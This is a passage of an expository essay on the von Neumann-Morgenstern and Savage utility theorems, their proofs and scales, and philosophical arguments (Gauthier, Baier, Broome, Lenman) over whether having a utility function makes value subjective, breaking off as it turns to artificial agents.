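# Utility axioms and subjective value in artificial agents

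## What do the axioms of utility say, and what do they prove?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every outcome an agent might face. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles obey four conditions, or axioms, then the agent always ranks gambles by their expected utility under some utility function. A gamble's expected utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem is the foundation of expected utility theory.

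Some philosophers and economists have read the result as showing that value is only a measure of each agent's own preferences. Some AI researchers have used it to argue that capable machines will come to have utility functions of this kind, even if nobody builds them in. To assess either claim, we need to know what the axioms require and what follows from them.

### Preferences and lotteries

An outcome is one way things could turn out, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. A preference is an agent's ranking of one option against another. L ≽ M means that the agent ranks L at least as high as M. If L ≽ M but not M ≽ L, the preference is strict, written L ≻ M. If L ≽ M and M ≽ L, the agent is indifferent, written L ∼ M.

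Many economists treat a preference as a disposition to choose, so preferring tea means being disposed to choose it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists treat it as a mental attitude, a judgement that one option is better, which explains the choice but is distinct from it. The mathematics below works on either reading, but the plausibility of the axioms depends on which reading is used, as the first axiom will show.

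A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to 1. A sure thing is also a lottery, one that gives a single outcome probability 1. Two lotteries can be combined into a third. If a weighted coin lands heads with probability p, and the agent receives lottery L on heads and lottery N on tails, the combined lottery is written pL + (1−p)N. For example, let L be an even chance of outcomes A and C, and let N be outcome B for certain. Tossing a fair coin to choose between L and N gives a 25% chance of A, a 50% chance of B and a 25% chance of C.

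The theory assumes that a two-stage gamble is the same lottery as a one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities. It therefore cannot represent a preference for the suspense of a second draw, unless the descriptions of the outcomes include that suspense.

### Order and distance

Numbers on an ordinal scale show only the order of the options, just as finishing places in a race show who beat whom but not by how much. For a finite set of options, any ranking that is complete and free of cycles has an ordinal utility function, and any other numbers in the same order represent the ranking equally well.

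On an interval scale, the distances between values are meaningful as well. Temperature is the standard example. Ten, twenty and forty degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The gap from twenty to forty is twice the gap from ten to twenty on both scales (20 against 10, and 36 against 18). But twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, since 68 is not twice 50. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales because they don't depend on the location of zero or the size of a degree, which are conventions.

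Earlier economists often wrote about utility as a quantity of satisfaction. By the 1930s the profession was giving this up, because nothing a shopper did seemed to depend on the quantity. If a shopper ranks every possible basket of apples and bananas, the ranking settles which affordable basket she buys and how many bananas she would give up for one more apple. Changing the utility numbers doesn't change what she buys, as long as their order stays the same. Vilfredo Pareto introduced this ordinal approach in 1906. John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen introduced the terms "ordinal" and "cardinal" in 1934, using "cardinal" for scales that measure how far apart options are. According to *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002), the new economics of preferences seemed to have permanently eliminated both utility and the old tie between economics and utilitarianism.

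Utility came back almost at once, because game theory relies on averages. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit any pattern in a player's choices, so the best defence is to toss the coin. A player who randomises is choosing among lotteries over outcomes, and finding the best plan requires averaging over the possible outcomes.

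We can't rank gambles by averaging ordinal utilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gamble offers an even chance of two outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of two outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so now the second looks better. If the utilities represent only order, there is so far no fact about which gamble the agent should take.

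In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed, for the purposes of the book, that every participant wants money, and that money is identical, even in quantity, with whatever satisfaction the participant is after. They called their standpoint on utility "mainly opportunistic", but still thought utility might be measurable. They pointed out that precise measurements of heat came out of the mathematical theory of heat and did not precede it, and they saw no reason to think utility and preference worse notions than force, mass or charge. The first edition, in 1944, contained the axioms for numerical utility, and the second, in 1947, added the proof.

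### The four axioms

Let L, M and N be any lotteries.

Completeness is the axiom that, for any two lotteries L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The agent may be indifferent between two lotteries, but it must not have a gap, meaning a pair it does not rank. If preferences are dispositions to choose, completeness is almost automatic, because an agent who has to choose will choose something. The axiom is much more demanding if preferences are judgements. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person may well have no settled view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Many theorists therefore deny that rationality requires completeness. Most of them keep a weaker requirement from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that it be possible to fill in the gaps without violating the other axioms.

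Transitivity is the axiom that if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. It rules out cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, think such cycles can be reasonable when different features matter in different comparisons. For example, someone might prefer car A to car B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its beauty. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means. If comparing A with C changes how the agent sees A, then the description of the option should include that change, and the cycle disappears. This reply works, but the more finely one may redescribe the options, the less the axiom forbids.

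Continuity is the axiom that if L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

pL + (1−p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1−q)N.

In words, some gamble between the best and worst options is better than the middle one, and some other such gamble is worse. So no outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than the middle option, and none is so good that any chance of it makes a gamble better. Many people balk at this and say they would not accept any probability of death in exchange for an otherwise certain $10. The standard reply is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a tiny chance of death. That seems right about how people behave, but someone could still insist that some losses should never be risked at any odds, and that person rejects the axiom.

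Independence is the axiom that, for any probability p above 0,

L ≻ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≻ pM + (1−p)N.

If the weighted coin lands tails, the agent receives N whichever option it chose. If the coin lands heads, the agent receives L or M, depending on its choice. Since the choice makes no difference on tails, the agent should choose as if heads were certain, so mixing in N should not change how it ranks L and M.

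The strict preference sign in that formula matters because it excludes some agents whose preferences no utility function fits. One example is an agent who cares only about whether the best prize is possible at all. This agent is indifferent between all lotteries with some chance of the prize, and prefers any of them to a lottery with no chance. These preferences are complete and transitive, and they obey a weaker form of independence, on which mixing may turn a strict preference into a tie but never reverse it. But no utility function fits them, because an even chance of the prize or nothing would have to be worth exactly as much as the prize for certain, and also halfway between the prize and nothing.

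Of the four axioms, independence is the one experiments have challenged most. In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, risky option | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
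| First choice, safe option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, riskier option | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice, less risky option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people take the safe $2,400 in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. The two choices differ only in the last column, and within each choice that column is the same for both options. So the independence axiom requires the same pick both times.

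No utility function can fit the popular pattern of choices. We can set the utility of $0 at 0. Taking the safe option in the first choice then means that u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.66·u($2,400), which simplifies to 0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500). Taking the riskier option in the second choice means that 0.33·u($2,500) > 0.34·u($2,400). These inequalities contradict each other, whatever utilities the person assigns to the two amounts.

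People who choose this way often explain that ending up with nothing is worse when they could have had $2,400 for sure, which sounds sensible. If so, "$0 after turning down a certain $2,400" is a different outcome from plain "$0", and describing the outcomes this way removes the violation. Broome answers apparent violations of transitivity in the same way, with the same drawback.

### The theorem and its proof

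Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. The theorem is that an agent's preferences obey the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number u(x) to each outcome x, such that for all lotteries L and M

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x).

Here L(x) and M(x) are the probabilities of outcome x in lotteries L and M, and each sum runs over all outcomes. The number u(x) is the agent's vNM utility for x. Results like this are called representation theorems because they show that a set of preferences has a certain kind of numerical description.

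Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that sensible people maximise the expectation of some function of their wealth, which need not be the wealth itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula has the same form. According to the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, their major contribution was the attempt to ground it in axioms about preferences over lotteries. They derive the utility from the ranking of lotteries, whereas Bernoulli starts with the utility and uses it to work out the choice.

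The proof is constructive, meaning it gives a method for finding the numbers. It is easiest to follow with three outcomes, A, B and C, where the agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C.

Begin by fixing the two ends of the scale. Let u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. With more than three outcomes, completeness and transitivity guarantee that there is a best and a worst, perhaps with ties, and these take the same two numbers. (If the agent is indifferent between everything, a constant function will do and there is nothing left to prove.)

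Next, consider gambles that yield A with some probability and C otherwise. The agent always prefers the gamble with the higher chance of A. Suppose the first gamble gives a 70% chance of A and the second a 40% chance. We can split the outcomes so that both gambles give A in 40% of cases and C in another 30%. In the remaining 30%, the first gamble gives A and the second gives C. The agent prefers A to C, so by independence it prefers the first gamble.

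Suppose the chance of A in a gamble between A and C rises from 0 to 1. At 0 the gamble is just C, which is worse than B, and at 1 it is just A, which is better. The gamble improves as the chance of A rises, so there is a single crossover point at which it stops being worse than B and starts being better. The gamble at that point can't be better than B, because then, by continuity, mixing in some more C would give a gamble with a lower chance of A that was still better than B, and the crossover would have to be lower. It can't be worse than B either, because then mixing in some more A would give a gamble that was still worse, and the crossover would have to be higher. By completeness, the agent must therefore be indifferent between B and the gamble at the crossover. Textbooks often include the existence of this gamble in the continuity axiom, which makes this argument unnecessary.

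Suppose the agent finds B exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Then we set u(B) = 0.7.

The last step extends this to every lottery. Suppose that L gives A with probability 20%, B with probability 50% and C with probability 30%, while M gives A with probability 40%, B with probability 10% and C with probability 50%. These are hard to compare directly because M has a higher chance of both the best outcome, A, and the worst, C. But B is as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, so by independence, replacing B with that gamble makes neither lottery better or worse. Both lotteries then contain only A and C, and the total chance of A is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55 in L and 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.47 in M. The agent prefers L because it gives a higher chance of A.

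Those two totals are also the lotteries' expected utilities. For L, 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55, and the same calculation gives 0.47 for M. In general, a lottery's expected utility on this scale equals the chance of the best outcome in the simple gamble that the agent considers exactly as good. Ranking lotteries by expected utility therefore reproduces the agent's own ranking.

Conversely, if an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function u, its preferences satisfy the axioms. Any two numbers can be compared, and "at least as great as" is transitive, so the ranking is complete and transitive. The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts. A part that two mixtures share with the same weight therefore cancels when they are compared, which gives independence. The average also changes continuously with the weights, which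 gives continuity.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) uses the proof assistant Lean 4 to check a version of the theorem by machine. However, the continuity axiom printed in the paper also covers cases where the middle lottery ties with the best one. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy both this axiom and independence.

The theorem establishes that a suitable u exists for an agent that obeys the axioms, but the agent need not calculate anything or have heard of utility. The axioms also do not require the agent to be bold or cautious about money. Someone with $1,000 in savings may refuse to stake it all on a 20% chance of $10,000, even though the gamble pays $2,000 on average. She breaks no axiom by refusing. Her utility function has u($1,000) > 0.2·u($10,000) + 0.8·u($0), which already reflects her caution about money. The theorem does not address whether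 anything compels an agent to obey the axioms.

### How much the numbers mean

Setting A at 1 and C at 0 was arbitrary. We could instead set A at 25 and C at 5. The agent is still indifferent between B and the 70% gamble, so the utility of B must equal the gamble's expected utility, 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 5 = 19. Once we choose numbers for the two ends of the scale, the agent's preferences determine the utility of every other outcome.

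The new utility function is v = 20u + 5, where u is the old one. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation, and it doesn't change how expected utility ranks lotteries. On the new scale, L has an expected utility of 16 and M has 14.4, so L still ranks higher. The argument about B also shows that any function whose expected value gives the same ranking of lotteries must put B seven-tenths of the way from C to A, so it must be a positive affine transformation of u.

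A change that preserves only the order of the numbers can misdescribe the agent's preferences between lotteries. Squaring the original numbers gives A = 1, B = 0.49 and C = 0. These are still valid ordinal utilities, since A ranks above B and B above C. But the average for L is now 0.445 and the average for M is 0.449, which ranks M above L even though the agent prefers L. Preferences over lotteries therefore contain more information than preferences over sure things, and von Neumann and Morgenstern used this information to derive an interval scale from rankings alone.

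| | C | B | A | Lottery L | Lottery M | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utility u | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.47 | L |
| Rescaled, 20u + 5 | 5 | 19 | 25 | 16 | 14.4 | L |
| Squared, u² | 0 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.445 | 0.449 | M |

Rescaling doesn't change the ratios of differences between utilities. The step from C to B is 0.7 on the first scale and 14 on the second, and the step from B to A is 0.3 and 6, so the first step is seven-thirds the size of the second on both scales. Rescaling does change the ratios of the utilities themselves, since B has 70% of A's utility on the first scale and 76% on the second. So no statement of the form "A is worth so many times as much as B" is true.

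There is no natural zero either. C scores 0 on one scale and 5 on the other, and it could just as well score −100, so the sign of the number does not show whether an outcome is good or bad. For similar reasons, the theorem gives no way to compare one agent's units with another's.

Under the axioms, "seven-thirds the size" means only that the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. We would need further argument to show that this number also measures strength of desire, or value in some fuller sense.

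### Savage and the origin of the probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities of outcomes as given. That is reasonable in a casino, but most decisions don't come with known probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit may have excellent weather statistics for the region, but they don't settle the chance of a storm on the day she climbs. She has to estimate that chance herself before the theorem can be applied to her decision.

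In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey outlined a way to derive both utilities and probabilities from an agent's preferences, but he did not give a full proof. The statistician Leonard Savage used different axioms to work out a complete theory, called subjective expected utility, in a 1954 book.

Savage replaced lotteries with acts. There is a set of possible states of the world, which the agent does not control and about which it may be uncertain, and there is a set of outcomes, which it cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, going out without an umbrella is the act that yields a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains. Taking the umbrella yields a merely comfortable stroll either way. No probabilities appear anywhere in this description. The theorem is that if the agent's preferences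 over acts obey Savage's axioms, then there are a probability function P and a utility function u such that the agent ranks each act f by

U(f) = Σ P(s)u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s and f(s) is the outcome of the act in state s. The utility function is again unique up to a positive affine transformation. The probability function is simply unique.

Preferences alone can yield probabilities, as a simple bet illustrates. Someone is offered a choice between a prize if a coin lands heads and the same prize if it lands tails. If she strictly prefers the first bet, then presumably she thinks heads more likely. Savage turned this observation into a definition, on which considering one event more likely than another means preferring to stake a good prize on it rather than on the other.

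Comparing many events then gives numerical probabilities. If there are a hundred tickets in a hat and the agent does not care which of them carries the prize, it assigns each ticket a probability of 1%. If it is also indifferent between winning the prize if it rains and winning the prize if someone draws one of the first thirty tickets, it assigns rain a probability of 30%. This is the same method as the 70% gamble for B, except that here the prize is fixed and the event varies.

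Savage's axioms are largely there to make it safe to infer an agent's probabilities from its bets. The agent must rank all acts, completely and transitively. When comparing two acts, it must ignore any states in which they have the same outcome. This is the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of the independence axiom for lotteries. The agent's ranking of outcomes must also be the same in every state, since otherwise its bets would be misleading. Someone who would rather win an umbrella if it rains than if it stays dry may simply have more use for an umbrella in the rain, so her choice of bet doesn't show whether she expects rain. The size of the prize must not affect which event the agent prefers to bet on. The last two axioms are more like conditions for the measurement to work than rules of good sense. The agent must not be indifferent between everything, and it must be possible to divide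 the states finely enough to determine exact probabilities.

The axioms require the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including the act that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Nobody could perform that act, so it is a little odd to ask how anyone ranks it against the others. But the proof relies on such acts, which give the same outcome in every state, to include sure outcomes in the ranking.

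The word "subjective" in "subjective expected utility" refers mostly to probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities to be objective chances, whereas Ramsey and Savage took them to be degrees of belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. *On rereading Savage* (2021) gives two reasons why the theory needs subjective probability. People bet on one-off events, such as an election, that have no long-run frequency, and they differ in beliefs and temperament, so two people may have different probabilities for the same event. The paper also notes that Savage preferred the word "personalistic". In the preface to a later edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he called statisticians who shared his views "personalists".

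The utilities are likewise personal, since they come from one agent's preferences and describe that agent. Savage's axioms do not include the much bigger claim that value itself depends on anyone's attitudes.

Savage's theorem does not even establish that P and u represent what the agent believes and wants. P is the only probability function that works in Savage's formula, but an agent's preferences might fit the formula and still have little to do with its beliefs and desires. Lyle Zynda made this objection in 2000, and Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg pressed it in 2011. A quite different formula might also describe the same preferences and be closer to how the agent actually makes decisions. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* is an inference to the best explanation: if someone's preferences fit the formula, the most likely reason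 is that P and u track her beliefs and desires. That may well be a sensible inference about a person, but the axioms alone do not prove it.

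## Does having a utility function mean having subjective values?

Some people argue from the utility theorem to subjective value, meaning value that depends on an agent's attitudes. The argument has the following steps.

1. If an agent's preferences are coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms, then the agent has a utility function.
2. That utility function measures the agent's own preferences.
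3. The value of an outcome is what the utility function measures.
4. So value depends on the agent's preferences, which makes it subjective.

The theorem establishes the first premise. It also establishes the second if "measures" means only that ranking lotteries by expected utility reproduces the agent's ranking. It does not establish the third, because neither the axioms nor the proof includes the concept of value.

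The first two premises don't establish the conclusion without the third. Suppose there were a correct ranking of outcomes and gambles that obeyed the axioms and did not depend on what anyone wanted. Suppose also that a very conscientious person preferred things in exactly that order. She would have a utility function that measured her preferences, but her preferences would depend on the value of things, not the other way round. The first two premises would be true and the conclusion false. The proof doesn't need an agent at all. If we read "L ≽ M" as "L is at least as good as M", as John Broome does in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, the same steps produce a function that represents goodness.

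Something close to the third premise is nevertheless popular. According to Philosophy Now's *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, the central precept of contemporary utility theory is that a person's good consists in satisfying her preferences, and many economists, decision theorists and moral philosophers support this view. It concerns what is good for a person, which is narrower than value in general, and it needs its own defence.

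An agent can act on its own preferences without being selfish. In *Practical Rationality and Preference* (2001), Morris and Ripstein discuss parents who each buy a larger car to protect their children, and so make the roads more dangerous for everybody's children. These parents are acting on their own preferences, which are about their children's safety.

### Two readings of utility

Whether the argument works depends partly on what a utility function describes, which differs between the two readings of preference. On the behavioural reading, a utility function summarises choices. According to Quiggin, von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal nature of their utility had any normative significance, and Savage warned readers not to confuse it with the older notion of utility in riskless situations. Revealed-preference economics, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, goes furthest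 in this direction and reads preferences directly off choices. On this view, tea has more utility for someone because she is disposed to choose it, so it is a mistake to say that she chose it because it had more utility.

On the mentalist reading, utility describes the attitude behind the choice, so she orders tea because she wants it more.

A choice on its own reveals little about what an agent prefers, even though the behavioural reading looks more scientific because we can see choices but not attitudes. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) gives the example of Nicole, who is on a date with Andrew. She loves chocolate cake but orders the fruit salad, because she thinks Andrew likes women with healthy eating habits and she wants him to call her. A few weeks later Michelle is in the same position and orders the cake. Perhaps she thinks Andrew likes women who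 enjoy their food, has no idea what he likes, wants the cake more than the phone call, wants him to see what she is really like, or has already lost interest in him. Because different combinations of beliefs and desires could lead to the same order, we can't tell which preference it reflects without knowing what Michelle believes, and we can't infer that from the order either.

Savage's theorem doesn't remove the difficulty, because it needs preferences between impossible acts as well, and no record of actual choices would contain those.

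Brandom (2011) points out in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?* that the behavioural reading also cannot describe some of the failures that a theory of rationality is supposed to criticise. A smoker may sincerely say that on balance he prefers not to smoke. If preferences are whatever his choices show, then he prefers smoking and there is no conflict to discuss. Similarly, no utility function fits the choices of someone who picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If having preferences just means choosing in a way that some utility function fits, he has no preferences among the three. Lacking preferences is not irrational, so the theory cannot count his choices as a mistake.

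On the behavioural reading, utility only summarises choices, so the second premise is close to true by definition, but the third is hard to believe. Lenman (2000), in *Preferences in their Place*, borrows Harry Frankfurt's example of a heroin addict who desperately wants his next fix but does not value it at all. The fix would have a high utility based on his choices. On the mentalist reading, utility describes a deeper attitude, so the third premise is more plausible, but the second goes beyond what the theorem proves. An argument that uses the behavioural reading for the second premise and the mentalist reading for the third is not valid.

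### Gauthier's defence

The philosopher David Gauthier (1986) gives the fullest defence of the argument in *Morals by agreement*, and he does not rely on raw choices. He tries to show that rational agents pursuing their own ends would agree to moral constraints on how they pursue them. To avoid assuming morality at the start, he needs an account of value without morality in it, which he gives in the second chapter.

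Gauthier begins by rejecting the purely behavioural view. He argues that a preference has a behavioural dimension, shown in what a person chooses, and an attitudinal dimension, shown in what she says. If the two conflict, as they do in the smoker, there is no single preference for utility to measure. Even when they agree, utility measures the preference only if it is "considered", meaning that it rests on adequate experience and reflection.

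Crawl Across the Ocean's *19. Morals By Agreement* (2009), a summary of the chapter, gives three examples of flawed choices. Someone drinks a glass of wine without knowing it is poisoned. Someone picks a poor wine for his dinner because he has never tasted a better match. Someone agrees to a proposal on impulse and regrets it at once. Each choice is a poor guide to what the person would prefer with better information, more experience or a little more thought.

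These conditions restrict how a person arrives at a preference but not what she may prefer. Gauthier, for instance, rejects the common view that rationality requires some concern for one's own future. In his view, someone who never thinks about tomorrow chooses irrationally because her preferences are not considered, but someone who thinks carefully about tomorrow, foresees the consequences and still doesn't care is not irrational. He holds that prudence is rational only for people who have a considered preference for being prudent. He also accepts David Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

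Considered preferences must also be coherent, meaning that they satisfy the formal conditions that give utility an interval scale. So Gauthier's version of the third premise is that utility measures value when the preferences behind it are coherent and considered. This version handles the case of the poisoned wine, and perhaps that of the addict, if he would disown his craving on reflection.

The last step is the claim that value is both subjective, because it measures preference, and relative, because it measures an individual's preference. Gauthier, as quoted in Crawl Across the Ocean, writes, "What is good is good ultimately because it is preferred". On this view, it is also good only from the standpoint of those who prefer it. A theory of value can accept that value is subjective without accepting that it is relative, or the reverse.

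| | Relative to each agent | The same for every agent |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on attitudes | An outcome is good for you to the extent that you prefer it (Gauthier) | An outcome is good to the extent that it satisfies everyone's preferences, taken together |
| Does not depend on attitudes | Your health is good for you, whether or not you want it | Suffering is bad, whoever suffers and whatever anyone thinks of it |

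Gauthier argues for putting value in the top row by rejecting a rival view. In a passage that Lenman quotes, he describes an opponent who insists that "value is not a measure, but a norm or standard for preference", so that a rational preference is one that follows the value of things. Drawing on the work of the philosopher Gilbert Harman, Gauthier replies that we can explain what people choose by their beliefs and preferences. Adding objective values does not improve the explanation, he argues, so we have no good reason to believe in them.

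This is a serious argument, but an opponent can answer that a standard for preferences is meant to judge choices, not to explain them. Whoever is right, the argument doesn't use the axioms, so a person could accept either without the other. Gauthier's theory uses the axioms to put value on a scale, but its claim that value is subjective rests on the case against objective value.

### Choosing for a reason

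The philosopher Kurt Baier (1988), in *Rationality, Value, and Preference*, doubts that Gauthier's account of rationality can support the moral theory Gauthier bases on it. One of his examples is Jill, who would prefer to dance with Jack but sits the dance out because her mother has forbidden it. According to Baier, Jill acts against her preference but for a reason, and if the reason is good, her choice is not irrational. So rational choice need not follow preference, and rationality cannot consist only of maximising a measure of preference.

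Baier insists that Jill preferred dancing to sitting out, and that she sat out because her mother had forbidden her to dance. One could reply that she did act on her preferences, because she preferred sitting out and obeying her mother to dancing and disobeying her. Baier accepts that her choice can be reported in those words, but he complains that Gauthier and the economists have stretched the word "preference" to include desires, motives, considerations and reasons.

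This complaint seems to me the stronger part of the reply, because the third premise has a problem whichever way we read "preference". If the word has its ordinary meaning, Jill is a counterexample. If it means whatever moves an agent to act, she is not, but then the claim that value measures preference is no longer very informative. Perhaps Jill prefers to obey because she has a good reason to, in which case the reason comes before the preference.

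Baier also questions the requirement that choices and stated attitudes agree. Our smoker could meet this requirement by giving up cigarettes, or by continuing to smoke but no longer saying that he would prefer not to. If only agreement matters, either will do. Baier notes that someone might reach agreement by changing the wrong one, whether the choice or the attitude. Judging which one is wrong requires a standard other than agreement.

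Gauthier treats consideration as a condition of rational preference, but he also allows that a choice based on an insufficiently considered preference need not be irrational. Baier concludes that either a preference can be rational without full consideration, or a choice can be rational even though the preference behind it is not. He also disputes Gauthier's view that a person who would destroy the world to spare a finger is mad but not irrational. Baier replies that some of the best studies of insanity in law treat it as a form of irrationality, and that in ordinary life we readily call certain fears and fits of anger irrational.

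Brandom questions the same point, but more sympathetically. He thinks Gauthier was right to separate what people say they prefer from what they choose, but asks what a stated preference expresses when the person is not disposed to choose accordingly. He answers that it expresses a commitment. Someone who says she prefers listening to Bach over Brahms commits herself, other things being equal, to choosing Bach when given the choice. People sometimes fail to keep such commitments, which is why the smoker's two preferences can conflict.

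If Brandom is right, considered preferences contain a standard that choices can fail to meet. That is awkward for Gauthier, who wanted to explain reasons for action by preferences and now seems to need something like reasons to explain preferences. It is less damaging to the view that values are subjective, because the listener's standard still comes from her. She commits only herself to Bach and could say "I prefer Bach" without implying anything about what anyone else should choose.

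### Attitudes without measurement

Even if Gauthier is right that there are no objective values, it doesn't follow that value is a measure of preference. Lenman distinguishes two ways talk about value might reflect the speaker's preferences. It might report them, so that "motherhood is good" means "I have a preference for motherhood". Or it might express them without being about them, much as someone who says "snow is white" expresses a belief but is talking about snow. Philosophers call the second view expressivism.

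Disagreement is a problem for the reporting view. If Vito says that motherhood is good and Michael says that it isn't, they seem to contradict each other. But on the reporting view, each man has described himself, and both descriptions can be true. Expressivism avoids this problem by treating the two statements as expressions of conflicting attitudes to motherhood.

An expressivist can reject the third premise. If I want something, I may well regard it as valuable, but my wanting it doesn't make it valuable, just as my believing that snow is white doesn't make it white. Lenman adds that people rarely mention their preferences when deciding what to do. Vito sends his mother chocolates because they will please her. He probably wouldn't say he sends them to satisfy a desire of his own, even if he would never have sent them without that desire.

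Expressivism has well-known problems. For example, it is hard to say what "motherhood is good" expresses in a sentence that starts with "if", where the speaker isn't endorsing anything. Lenman acknowledges that the view is controversial. But it is a standard option for people who doubt objective value, and it gives them no reason to equate value with utility.

Gauthier's moral theory may not need value to be subjective. Morris (1988), in *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*, and Gauthier both note that the theory requires only that value be relative to individuals, and that some objective theories also hold this. Agent-relative value is value for a particular agent, and it need not depend on what that agent wants.

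Two farmers bargaining over water from a shared river each have something to gain, and a gain for one is not automatically a gain for the other. The bargain is the same whether water is good for each farmer because he wants it or because his family will go hungry without it. The bargaining would end if both were trying to promote a single value, because they could then disagree only about how to promote it.

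Morris goes further and suggests that Gauthier can defend another of his assumptions, that the bargainers are self-interested, only by giving up subjectivism. If value measures whatever a person prefers, then a mother's concern for her child counts as much as her concern for herself, and it is not clear what justifies leaving it out of the theory.

### Do the numbers measure amounts of good?

Even if value is the same thing as preference, does utility measure how much value an outcome has? If B's utility is seven-tenths of the way from C's to A's, is the improvement in value from C to B more than twice the improvement from B to A?

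Take the earlier agent, with u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.7 and u(C) = 0, and let v = u². Ranking lotteries by the expected value of v got its preferences wrong, but we can change the rule along with the numbers. Rank each lottery L by

V(L) = (Σ L(x)√v(x))²,

which is the square of the expected root of v. The root of v is just u, so the sum inside the brackets is the lottery's expected utility. Squaring never changes the order of numbers that are zero or more. The new rule therefore ranks every lottery exactly as the old one did.

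| | On u, ranked by expected value | On v, ranked by the square of the expected root |
|---|---|---|
| Step from C to B | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Step from B to A | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Larger step | C to B | B to A |
| 20% A, 50% B, 30% C | 0.55 | 0.3025 |
| 40% A, 10% B, 50% C | 0.47 | 0.2209 |
| Preferred lottery | The first | The first |

The larger step is from C to B on u, and from B to A on v. We can't determine which is right from any choice between lotteries. This doesn't contradict the result that utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation, because that result covers only functions whose expected value gives the ranking, and it was our decision to use the expected value.

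The two descriptions allow different explanations of the same choice. Given the option of B for certain or a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, the agent takes B. If u measures good, B contains 0.7 units and the gamble contains 0.6 on average, so the agent takes the larger amount. If v measures good, B contains only 0.49 units, and the agent accepts less good than the gamble's average of 0.6 because it dislikes risk.

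The simplicity of u's rule is some reason to favour it, but to show that u measures amounts of good, we would need a check that does not come from choices between gambles. We have a comparable check for length. We could write down the exponential of every length and multiply the numbers when we lay two rods end to end, and nobody thinks this casts doubt on the metre. But we can also compare two gaps independently of either scale, by putting the same rod in each and seeing which has more room left.

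In a 1954 paper on classic and current notions of measurable utility, Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that earlier economists had used "utility" to mean something a person could discover by introspection, by comparing one increase in satisfaction with another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure instead derives utility from a person's preferences among gambles. Ellsberg saw no guarantee that the two procedures would produce the same numbers, and he thought using one word for both had caused a good deal of confusion. William Baumol made a similar point in a 1958 paper, *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal*. He argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers are useful for predicting how a person will rank some lottery tickets from how she ranks others, but are not meant to measure the strength of her feelings.

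A chapter of Broome's *Ethics out of Economics* (1999) discusses the word "utility". It once meant usefulness, and then came to mean a person's good. Economists later redefined it as whatever represents a person's preferences, but often wrote as though it still meant her good. Broome recommends keeping to the newer definition, so that the relation between utility and good remains an open question. One possible answer, which he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, is that the numbers in expected utility theory do measure amounts of good. He has some sympathy with this answer, because our idea of an amount of good may itself come partly from how much weight we give to outcomes when we decide under risk. If so, there may be no independent amount of good for a person to be cautious about, and the second story about our agent would make no sense. This argument is about what "amount of good" means, and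 people who think they can compare two improvements directly, without imagining a gamble, have no reason to accept it.

### A utility for any behaviour

The first premise has looked safe so far because it is just the theorem, but how much we learn from knowing that an agent has a utility function depends on what we count as an outcome.

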